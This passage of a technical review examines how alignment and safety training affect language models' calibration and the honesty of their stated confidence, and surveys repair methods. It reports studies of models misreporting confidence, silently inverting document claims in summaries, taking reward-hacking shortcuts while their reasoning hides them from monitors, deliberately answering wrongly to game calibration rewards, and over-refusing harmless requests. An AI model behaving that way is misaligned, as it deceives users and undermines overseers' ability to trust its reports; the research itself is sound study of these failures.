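Here the general training adds 0.17 to the ECE on both kinds of question. Safety data adds another 0.13 on sensitive questions but only 0.01 on harmless ones. Someone who compared only the base model with the last row on harmless questions would wrongly attribute the whole 0.18 rise to safety data.

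The test would have to be large, because with 1,000 questions the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the effect of 0.01 in the table. Using the same questions for every copy would reduce the noise, and repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs. Forcing a model to answer might also change its confidence, so the researchers should force answers to the harmless questions in the same way.

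Several studies come close to parts of this design. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models at successive stages of alignment on questions about cultural knowledge, some of them sensitive. Models refused more of the sensitive questions as alignment progressed, but the average accuracy score for the answers they did give rose from 0.48 for base models to 0.66 for fully trained ones. This suggests that alignment held back knowledge without erasing it. However, each stage changed more than safety, the accuracy scores exclude the questions that models refused, and accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse.

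Other researchers have varied the safety data itself. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that about 1,000 safety examples were enough to make reasoning models much safer, and that accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed stable however much safety data was tested. The mix of examples had more effect on refusals. Without 100 harmless examples in the data, models refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. In similar experiments with reinforcement learning, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) found that a larger share of safety prompts made models safer but slightly increased needless refusals.

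The reverse test, which removes a model's refusal behaviour, is inconclusive. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two finished models with versions that another developer had altered in this way. Stated confidence was slightly lower in one altered version and 0.11 higher in the other.

These results measure accuracy, refusals or the level of confidence, but none compares calibration in the same model trained with and without safety data. The experiments that varied the safety data had already produced most of the models needed for that comparison. The researchers could have measured those models' calibration without further training by giving them matched questions and recording the answer probabilities.

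## When a model's stated confidence departs from its internal confidence

Most of the experiments on alignment training measured internal confidence, but users usually see only the confidence the model states, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "this is probably safe". A safety rule can change this wording without changing the model's internal probabilities.

A model reports its uncertainty honestly if its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, credit Eikema and colleagues with a closely related idea, "faithful uncertainty", which requires a model to sound as decisive as its internal state warrants. Unlike calibration, neither definition depends on whether the model's answers are right.

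### Honest mistakes and calibrated misreports

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether a plant is poisonous to cats and gets 70 right. Four combinations of internal and stated confidence fit this result.

| | Stated confidence matches internal confidence | Stated confidence departs from internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence is calibrated | The model is 90% sure of 50 answers and 50% sure of the other 50, and says so. It gets 45 and 25 right. | Internal confidence and results are the same, but the model says "70%" every time. |
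| Stated confidence is miscalibrated | The model is 90% sure of all 100 answers and says so. | The model is 90% sure of 50 answers and 50% sure of the other 50, but says "99%" every time. |

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time about which plants are safe for cats. The first is 90% sure of every answer and says so. It reports its internal confidence accurately but is overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2. The second is 90% sure of some answers and 50% sure of the others, but it always says "70%". Its ECE is 0, yet every reply misstates its internal confidence by 20 percentage points. A cat owner who asks about one of the doubtful plants hears "70%" when the model is only 50% sure.

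Honesty, defined this way, still allows a developer to correct a model's overconfidence. Suppose a developer finds that answers with 90% internal confidence are right only 70% of the time, and trains the model to say "70%" for them. A person who feels 90% sure, and knows that such feelings are right 70% of the time, isn't lying when she says 70%. Given the model's record of accuracy, its internal confidence of 90% likewise supports a stated confidence of 70%. If a developer chose 70% because a higher number might alarm people, the number would have no such support.

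A tester can measure a model's honesty by averaging the gap between its stated and internal confidence over all replies. The average gap is 0.2 for the model that always states "70%" and 0.29 for the one that always states "99%". Estimating internal confidence from repeated samples adds noise, which can make an honest model look dishonest when there are few samples. For example, if a model would give an answer 60% of the time and states "60%", the answer's share in ten samples will still differ from 60% by about 12 percentage points on average.

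### Rules that act on the report

Suppose 1,000 people describe a rash to a health chatbot. Internally, it assigns a 2% probability of serious illness to 800 of them and 40% to the other 200. These probabilities are calibrated, so 16 people in the larger group and 80 in the smaller one are seriously ill, which is 9.6% of all users. Each user will see a doctor if they think their risk is above 5%.

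The table compares outcomes under different rules for what the chatbot may say. It assumes that users who hear only "unlikely" know the overall rate of 9.6%. The ECE and Brier score are calculated from users' resulting estimates of the risk.

| What the chatbot says | Risk users believe | ECE | Brier score | Users who see a doctor | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2%" or "40%", with or without a fixed disclaimer | 2% or 40% | 0 | 0.064 | 200 | 16 |
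| "Unlikely" every time | 9.6% | 0 | 0.087 | 1,000 | 0 |
| "2%" every time | 2% | 0.076 | 0.093 | 0 | 96 |

A compulsory disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor and could be wrong", appears in every reply, so it reveals nothing about any particular rash. It does harm if it replaces the model's stated probability, or if users read it as doubt about their own case. It also removes information if the model used to write "I could be wrong" only when it was unsure, because those words no longer distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones.

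If the operator forbids probabilities and the model calls every risk below 50% "unlikely", the two groups hear the same word. The ECE is still 0, but all 1,000 people see a doctor, 904 of them needlessly. If the model instead reassures everyone by saying "2%", nobody sees a doctor, and it misleads the 200 people at high risk most.

If the operator doubled every stated risk, a user who knew the rule could halve the number to get the original estimate. But when a rule gives different internal confidences the same wording, nobody can tell from the wording which confidence the model had. A refusal that conceals its reason loses information in the same way.

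Blanket warnings can still be useful. The example assumes calibrated internal confidence, but many aligned models are far too confident. When a model is about 93% confident and 40% accurate, as the earlier figures for Gemma-3-12B implied, a general warning brings users' trust closer to the model's actual accuracy, though it doesn't identify which answers to doubt.

Anthropic's explanation of its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives a more general reason to be wary of fixed wording. It says that strict rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic therefore keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise wants the model to use judgement. A compulsory disclaimer can also work badly in unanticipated situations, but it is easier to test. A tester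 can check for it with a text search, whereas checking that each warning fits the model's confidence requires measuring that confidence.

Models may also withhold probabilities without an explicit rule. Jackson and colleagues (2025), cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, found that language models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If deployed chatbots do the same, they would be less likely to give a probability to someone with a more worrying rash.

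### Turning a known probability into words

A model may lose information when it turns a number into a phrase, even with no safety rule. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this step alone by giving nine models the numbers directly. Each prompt contained 100 simulated risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, from an imaginary forecasting system. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

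The researchers varied the likelihood and the precision of the forecasts separately. They also set the task in six contexts, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. Their score, from 0 to 1, measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a deduction for phrases it never uses.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. It used the same phrase every time for the same underlying likelihood and chose phrases higher on the scale as the likelihood rose. The next best scores were 0.78 and 0.70, from two Qwen3 models. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Most models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers.

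The scores did not improve when the researchers put the summary statistics in the prompt, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. But the low certainty scores overstate the problem. With the logarithmic version of the deduction, a model that ordered its answers perfectly but used only two of the seven phrases would score log 2/log 7, or 0.36. All the simulated forecasts were also fairly precise, with standard deviations between about 0.7 and 7 percentage points, so there was little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored certainty by the spread of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

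The researchers found no consistent effect of the stakes on the scores. If safety training made models vaguer about dangerous subjects, the scores should have been lower for cancer and floods than for restaurants. The finding doesn't contradict Jackson and colleagues, because their models could decline to answer, while the models in this study had to choose a phrase. It suggests that caution on severe topics may affect whether a model gives a probability more than which words it picks.

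The models in this experiment described someone else's forecast. Describing its own confidence is harder for a model because the prompt doesn't include the number. GPT-5.4's likelihood score shows that a model can word different probabilities differently when the prompt gives them.

### A model that is 99% sure of everything

A model's stated confidence can carry almost no information about whether its answers are correct. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that Apple supplies to app developers. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.70, which implies that it was right about 29% of the time.

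The researchers also used the AUROC to measure how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.47.

Those answers came from guided generation, in which the software forces the output into a fixed structure by blocking tokens, which can distort probabilities. Stated confidence was still about 99% when the model wrote freely, so there is no sign that the format caused the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because the free-form test used partly different questions.

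Apple's software doesn't reveal the model's token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't compare stated and internal confidence directly. As an approximation, they drew five answers to each question and measured how well the answers agreed.

| Signal | AUROC, trivia questions | AUROC, maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Length of the reply | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

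The model's answers varied more when it was likely to be wrong, yet it kept saying it was 99% sure. This is good evidence of a misreport as well as an error, because the model's behaviour contained information about which answers to doubt that its stated confidence left out. An app can sample several answers to each question and withhold a response when they disagree. In one test, this raised accuracy from 43% to 83%, but the app answered only 28% of the questions.

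Other visible features of the replies gave users little help in judging whether a reply was right. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 such features, including length, hedging and readability, from about 3,000 confident replies. Its AUROC for distinguishing right replies from wrong ones was 0.55.

The model's safety guardrails are not a good explanation for this. The model refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, and a more permissive setting made no difference. But three other small models refused none of the texts, and their stated confidence was about as uninformative, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. None of the comparisons varied safety training.

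### Silent departures from the task

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) varied safety training, but they measured how faithfully models report a document rather than how confident the models are. They wrote 940 pairs of documents with matching structure and style. One document in each pair made a claim that models accept, and the other made a conflicting claim. For instance, one might conclude that a treatment is safe and the other that it is dangerous. The models had to summarise each document.

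A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note of disagreement. The worst failure was silent inversion, in which the summary stated the opposite of the document's claim without noting the change. Someone who read only the summary would mistake the model's view for the document's.

All the aligned models were 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points less faithful to claims they rejected. The researchers also compared successive versions of Tulu-3 70B, an open model. Its summaries of safety-related documents changed sharply when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning.

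| Summaries of safety-related documents | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Silently inverted | 6.2% | 46.9% |
| Hedged | 2.3% | 4.9% |

A reader can notice hedging, but it barely increased. About three-quarters of the lost faithfulness went into silent inversions, which look like normal summaries.

Zahraei and colleagues isolated the effect of safety training by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the safety data. This is close to the experiment that the previous section described as missing for calibration. After DPO, the model trained without safety data wrote summaries of safety-related documents that were 7.5 points more faithful, but its summaries of documents containing false facts or bad mathematics were slightly less faithful.

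The researchers call safety data a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but its role looks smaller in their overall figures. When they removed the data, the gap in faithfulness between accepted and rejected claims, averaged over all topics, fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. A model that learned in pre-training that a claim is false may correct it without any safety training. Removing the data also lowered the model's score for general ability from 64.3 to 59.1, so the two versions differed in more than safety.

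Silent inversion may also be rare outside the laboratory. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 replies inverted the claim. Even so, 37% to 46% of each model's direct summaries were unfaithful. The most common fault was hedging, such as replacing "confirmed" with "claims". Hedging bears more directly on uncertainty than inversion does, because a hedged summary understates how sure the original writer was.

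The results also show that a disclaimer can make a reply more honest. Telling models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own usually raised their faithfulness, but Gemma-3 12B's fell by 26.3 points on one group of sensitive documents. Without the instruction, that model had often reported the document's claim accurately and then added that it disagreed. The instruction banned this note, which had let the model keep the claim separate from its own belief.

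None of this measures confidence, because a model that inverts a claim might give a high probability to "the document says the treatment is dangerous" and still write the opposite, or it might have misread the document. The researchers came close to testing this when they had models choose a label for whether a document supports a statement. The gap averaged 33 points on safety topics across 19 open models, compared with 13 on facts and mathematics and under 1 on subjective topics. A tester could also record the probability the model gives each label.

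### When a penalty reaches the words

If training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning too, reading that reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering, fails as a way to catch a misreport. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning.

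Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

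If shortcuts grew as fast as the signs of them, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

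Training on graders' scores could change how much doubt a model expresses without changing how confident it is internally. If graders mark down replies that sound unsure, the model can raise its score by leaving out "I'm not certain", which is much easier than learning the answer. If they mark down confident replies about medicine, it can add hedges even to answers it gives every time it is asked the same question.

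The rise in unmentioned shortcuts from 11.2% to 36.4% can't be used to estimate how far stated confidence would drift from internal confidence. Google could compare what the model did with what it wrote because a shortcut leaves traces in the finished solution. A single answer doesn't show whether its probability was 60% or 95%, so comparing stated with internal confidence requires token probabilities or repeated samples.

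Training on wording can also change the answers, which a rule that edits finished replies can't do. Suppose a model calls a medicine safe in 70% of its replies and unsafe in 30%. It adds "I'm sure" to 90% of the "safe" replies and 20% of the "unsafe" ones. Now suppose training divides the probability of every reply containing "I'm sure" by ten and then rescales the total to one, as the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty allows. The share of "safe" becomes

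0.7 × (0.09 + 0.1) / (0.7 × (0.09 + 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.02 + 0.8)) = 0.35

Penalizing replies that sounded sure halved the share that called the medicine safe, from 70% to 35%, even though the penalty did not target claims about the medicine. This happened because the model usually sounded sure when it gave that answer. Using software to delete "I'm sure" from finished replies would have left the share at 70%.

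A model's wording can fail to match its behaviour even when nobody penalises the wording. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to take shortcuts during reinforcement learning. When training included a KL penalty, they still took shortcuts, but their reasoning described solving the task properly. A plausible explanation is that the penalty kept most of the text close to what the original model would have written, while the reward changed only the few tokens that affected the score.

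If the penalty affects expressions of confidence in the same way, a model could keep writing "probably" after training even though the probability it assigns to its answer has risen from 60% to 92%.

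## Methods that restore or keep calibration, and their cost in safety

Some methods restore a model's calibration after alignment training, and others change the training so that it harms calibration less. A method that undoes part of the alignment could also undo part of the safety training, so studies need to measure safety as well as calibration.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. The developer picks a number T, the temperature, raises every answer's probability to the power 1/T, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

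p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. The developer tries several values on questions with known answers and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error. In the earlier example, where training turned a calibrated 60% into 92%, a temperature of about 6 restores the 60%.

Xiao and colleagues used this method as a baseline on four aligned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It lowered their ECEs on multiple-choice questions from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11. Hu and colleagues point out that it can't improve accuracy because it never changes which answer the model ranks highest. They also note that it needs a set of labeled questions for each task and doesn't improve open-ended writing.

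A single temperature also can't correct the model's confidence on every question. When the reward in that example favoured the less likely answer, the model became 83% confident in an answer that was right 40% of the time. A temperature of 6 lowers this confidence to 57%, but no temperature can lower it to 40%, because the higher of two probabilities is always at least 50%.

Temperature scaling also cannot restore an answer whose probability is zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. After the mushroom filter removed "edible", the probabilities were 0 for edible, 0.667 for mildly upsetting and 0.333 for poisonous. A very high temperature moves them toward 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which takes "poisonous" further from its correct value of 0.15. A temperature of 0.4 brings "poisonous" to 0.15 but raises "mildly upsetting" to 0.85 instead of returning it to 0.30. The extra 0.55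 belongs to "edible", but it cannot be recovered from the filtered probabilities.

Whether flattening the probabilities makes a model less safe depends on how the software uses them. If it uses them only to report confidence, the replies don't change, so the rate of harmful ones stays the same. If it also samples from them, rare replies become more common. For example, if safety training has left a harmful reply with a probability of 0.1% and a refusal with the other 99.9%, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of the harmful reply to about 3%.

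### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues propose briefly training the aligned model further on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using the same kind of loss as pre-training, applied to the letter of the right answer. They argue that preference collapse causes the overconfidence. If so, learning the right answers should lower the model's confidence in wrong options by more than it raises its confidence in right ones.

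They trained each model on 3,000 questions from three multiple-choice sets and tested it on 2,000 others from the same sets.

| Model | ECE when aligned | After temperature scaling | After calibration-aware fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
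| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

The advantage over temperature scaling is less clear in the other results. On a set of questions from outside the training data, temperature scaling did about as well for one model and better for another. On the original question sets, temperature scaling had the lower error for all four models when the measure covered the probability of every option, not just the top one.

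Xiao and colleagues also define a threshold, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. If a model's accuracy is below this threshold, in what they call the calibratable regime, training can remove the calibration error without reducing accuracy. Some error must remain in the non-calibratable regime above it.

To show the second regime, they trained the models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 percentage points, and the final ECE was between 0.05 and 0.10 even though they added a penalty for calibration error. But accuracy on the outside questions rose by only 2 to 8 points, which means much of the gain was specific to the question sets used in training.

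The threshold describes what this training achieves better than what is possible. Two of the theorems assume that a model can represent any distribution. Such a model could keep all its answers and still reach an ECE of zero, but as uselessly as the model that always reports 66%.

Xiao and colleagues checked alignment by having GPT-4 compare replies from before and after the fine-tuning. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's replies 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. This comparison measures general quality, so a model could do well on it while refusing fewer harmful requests. This is worth checking because Mahmoud and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Their method of protecting refusals during further training might work here too.

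### Merging base and aligned weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Hu and colleagues mix the weights of a well-calibrated base model with those of its aligned version:

merged weights = (1 − w) × base weights + w × aligned weights

Interpolating in a straight line between the two models' weights requires no further training, only access to both sets. The main version of the method follows a curve instead, but both versions gave almost the same results.

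The researchers also measured safety at each value of w with two tests. ToxiGen uses machine-written hate speech, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, with ECE and accuracy measured on MMLU-Pro.

| Share of aligned weights (w) | ECE | Accuracy | Instructions followed | ToxiGen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
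| 0 (base model) | 0.02 | 42.4% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 44.1% | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 43.2% | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 41.4% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 0.53 | 39.8% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

With equal weights, the merged model has half the aligned model's ECE and is more accurate than either the aligned or the base model. But its ToxiGen score drops to the base model's level.

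Even a small share of base weights can remove much of the safety gain. Lowering the merge weight from 1 to 0.9 recovers a fifth of the lost calibration but erases about two-thirds of the gain in the ToxiGen score. Instruction following barely changes, so a developer who checked only accuracy, calibration and instruction following would miss the loss in safety. Qwen2.5-7B lost its entire ToxiGen gain. At 0.9, its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.28, while its ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3.

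Hu and colleagues reply that merging adds no new risk because the base model is already public, and that no merged model is less safe than the base. The first point is reasonable for misuse, since anyone who wants a model without safety training can download the base model. It doesn't address the risk to a company's users, who would get the merged model instead of the aligned one.

The second point conflicts with the paper's own figures. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model. All nine Gemma merges scored between 57.2% and 58.8% on hazardous knowledge, above the base model's 56.2%. These differences are small and could be noise. But a merged model can score outside its parents' range on any measure, as the accuracy results show, so its safety needs testing too.

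Neither safety test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. The ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to equal weights, which suggests that it had reached a floor and couldn't show any further loss.

Hu and colleagues suggest using different proportions of base weights in different layers, which might lose less, but they didn't test it. Huang and colleagues traced overconfidence to the last layers, while Son and colleagues found that the signal shared by different kinds of refusal peaked in earlier layers. Using more base weights in the last layers might therefore reduce overconfidence while preserving the decision to refuse. It could also damage the later signals that distinguish between reasons for refusing.

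### The smallest change that satisfies a rule

If repairs cost safety, it may be better to avoid the damage during training. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, let a developer specify what a model's outputs should be like and then look for the distribution that achieves this with the smallest KL divergence from the original. A rule can apply to every output ("no text may name an edible mushroom") or to a share of them ("half of the biographies should be about women"). The solution has the form

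q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(Σ λᵢ × φᵢ(y))

where each φᵢ measures a feature of the output, such as whether it mentions a woman, and the λᵢ are numbers chosen to give each feature the required average.

When a rule applies to every output, the solution is the truncated distribution, so perfect training would reproduce truncation's calibration error. A rule that sets how often an answer appears is more flexible. If the operator requires "edible" to appear 10% of the time, the mushroom probabilities become 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. These are correct if 10% of such mushrooms are edible, but if 10% is only the risk the operator will accept, the probabilities are still not based on how often such mushrooms are edible.

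Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to approximate such distributions. In one test, which required very positive text, a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. The model trained with distributional control stayed closer to the original and used a wider vocabulary.

However, the method didn't fully enforce the rules. When the target was for all biographies to be about scientists and half to be about women, 75% were about scientists and 29% about women. Of the four professions tested, sport had the best result, at 93%. A safety rule with gaps this large would still need an output filter, and redrawing the rejected outputs would distort the probabilities again. The experiments measured variety, not calibration, and newer models might follow the rules more closely than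 GPT-2 did.

### Other penalties for leaving the original model

The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is KL(p‖p₀), where p is the model in training and p₀ is the original. It allows the model to stop producing most of the original's possible outputs, as long as the remaining ones were fairly probable under the original. The reversed version, the forward KL divergence KL(p₀‖p), heavily penalises the model for losing any output the original might have produced, so it preserves more variety.

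Wang and colleagues compared these two penalties and several others on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from their calibration experiment. Strengthening any of the penalties limited the rise in calibration error, but the model learned less with some than with others. It ranked the reply that people preferred above the other 67.2% of the time with the usual penalty and 54.3% of the time with the forward KL divergence, compared with 50% for guessing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, reached 66.8% and produced slightly more varied output than the usual penalty.

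The preferences concerned harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a model that barely learned them probably learned little about safety. The mathematics also suggests that the forward KL divergence makes a rule harder to enforce. With reward r(y) and penalty strength b, the best distribution is

p(y) = p₀(y) × b / (c − r(y))

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the mushroom model loses 10 × b points for answering "edible" and nothing for any other answer. With the usual penalty, the probability of "edible" falls from 55% to less than 0.01%. With the forward KL divergence, it falls only to about 5%. A penalty that protects the model's original uncertainty also protects the answers that the rule forbids.

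### Diverse preference learning

The usual KL penalty does two things at once. It rewards variety, and it keeps the model's replies close to those the original would have given. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, separate these two effects. Their model maximises

average reward + a × entropy(p) − b × cross-entropy(p, p₀)

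Entropy measures the variety of the model's replies. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p₀(y) over those replies, so it is high when the original model would rarely have written them. Setting a equal to b gives the usual KL penalty, and raising a gives more variety.

The best distribution is the one from ordinary training, raised to the power b/a and rescaled. The method therefore amounts to temperature scaling with T = a/b, applied to whole replies instead of single tokens. The difference matters for long texts. When Slocum and colleagues sampled stories from an ordinary aligned model at a token temperature of 1.4, many contained strings of non-words. Their method gave similar variety at T = 2 with much less damage. When the answer is a single letter, the two kinds of temperature scaling have the same effect in theory, and the same limits.

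The researchers tested the calibration of a version of Mistral-7B on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Ordinary preference training made the model less calibrated than it was before. Raising T made it better calibrated than the starting model, with about the same accuracy as after ordinary training.

They also show that with a = 1, the model gives each reply in proportion to the share of people who prefer it, adjusted for how likely the original model was to give that reply. This suits questions of opinion, such as how to reduce income inequality. On a factual question, it calibrates the model to what people prefer rather than what is true, and 80% of people may prefer a comforting but false answer.

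The same property could be dangerous when requests are harmful. Suppose 80% of raters prefer that the model refuse a request, 20% prefer that it comply, and the original model is equally likely to do either. With b = 0.1, ordinary training leaves about a one-in-a-million chance that the model complies. The chance is 0.1% at T = 2 and 20% at a = 1. Slocum and colleagues used harmlessness preferences in some of their training, but their main experiments measured quality, variety, problem-solving and calibration, not safety.

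### Paying a model for honest confidence

The methods so far try to preserve or recover the original model's probabilities. Another approach is to reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model reason, give an answer and state a confidence q. The reward is

A − (q − A)²

where A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term pays for a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

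It makes honesty the best policy for the following reason. Suppose the answer is right with probability p.

1. The average Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)².
2. The average reward is p minus this amount, which simplifies to p² − (q − p)².
3. Whatever the answer, the reward is highest when q = p, because any other confidence makes the last term larger.
4. An honest model therefore earns p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

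For example, a model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if its stated confidence is 60%, and 0.26 if its stated confidence is 92%. If it switches to an answer with a 40% chance of being right, it can score at most 0.16 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with supporting paragraphs. For some questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure.

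| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy on the training task, and its stated confidence became informative. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the model rewarded only for correct answers, so its low ECE doesn't come from stating the same confidence every time. In a separate run on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

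The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects, where the ECE was still 0.21. The experiment compared stated confidence with accuracy but not with the model's internal confidence, so it can't show that the model reports its internal state honestly. It also can't show whether the method weakens safety training, because it started with a base model that had none.

### When a wrong answer pays

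A small change to the reward can make a model give wrong answers on purpose. If the reward contains only the Brier score, a model that honestly states 60% confidence loses 0.24 on average, while one that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence loses nothing.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence has to maximise p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c), so at c = p the slopes must cancel:

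p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0

f must also never fall and g must never rise as confidence increases, and a right answer must earn at least as much reward as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. RLCR's reward meets these conditions. If the Brier term counts double, the average reward for an honest answer is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%, so a model scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, deliberate errors score higher whenever p is below about 65%.

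Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with each reward. The table shows each model's accuracy on questions with some of the source texts removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
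| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The relative losses were greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts, because those are the ones where a model benefits from giving up. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with zero confidence. Anyone who saw only these replies might mistake them for modesty, although the models could have answered some of the questions correctly.

The theory shows which behaviour the reward favours, but not whether training will produce it. On one set of mathematics problems, the double Brier score did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time, but on another set it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Even a reward that met all the theory's conditions lowered accuracy on the easier problems in the second set from 53% to 33%.

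Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the exams that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a confidence target t sets the penalty for a wrong answer. Averaging such exams over many values of t gives a reward that meets the conditions. The weight on each value determines whether overconfidence or underconfidence is penalized more, so a developer most worried about confident errors can choose a reward that favors underconfidence. In most of the experiments, the models' errors shifted in the intended direction.

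### Rewarding accuracy and confidence separately

RLCR adds its rewards for accuracy and calibration and applies the sum to everything the model writes. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals then interfere. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, an update that makes right answers more probable also raises its confidence, which was already too high.

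Their method, DCPO, keeps the rewards apart:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. It does this eight times for each question.
3. The tokens before the marker earn a reward only for a right answer.
4. The confidence tokens earn a reward for being close to a target, which blends whether this answer was right with the share of the eight answers that were right.

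Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and averaged the results over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.44 |
| Reward for right answers only | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 |

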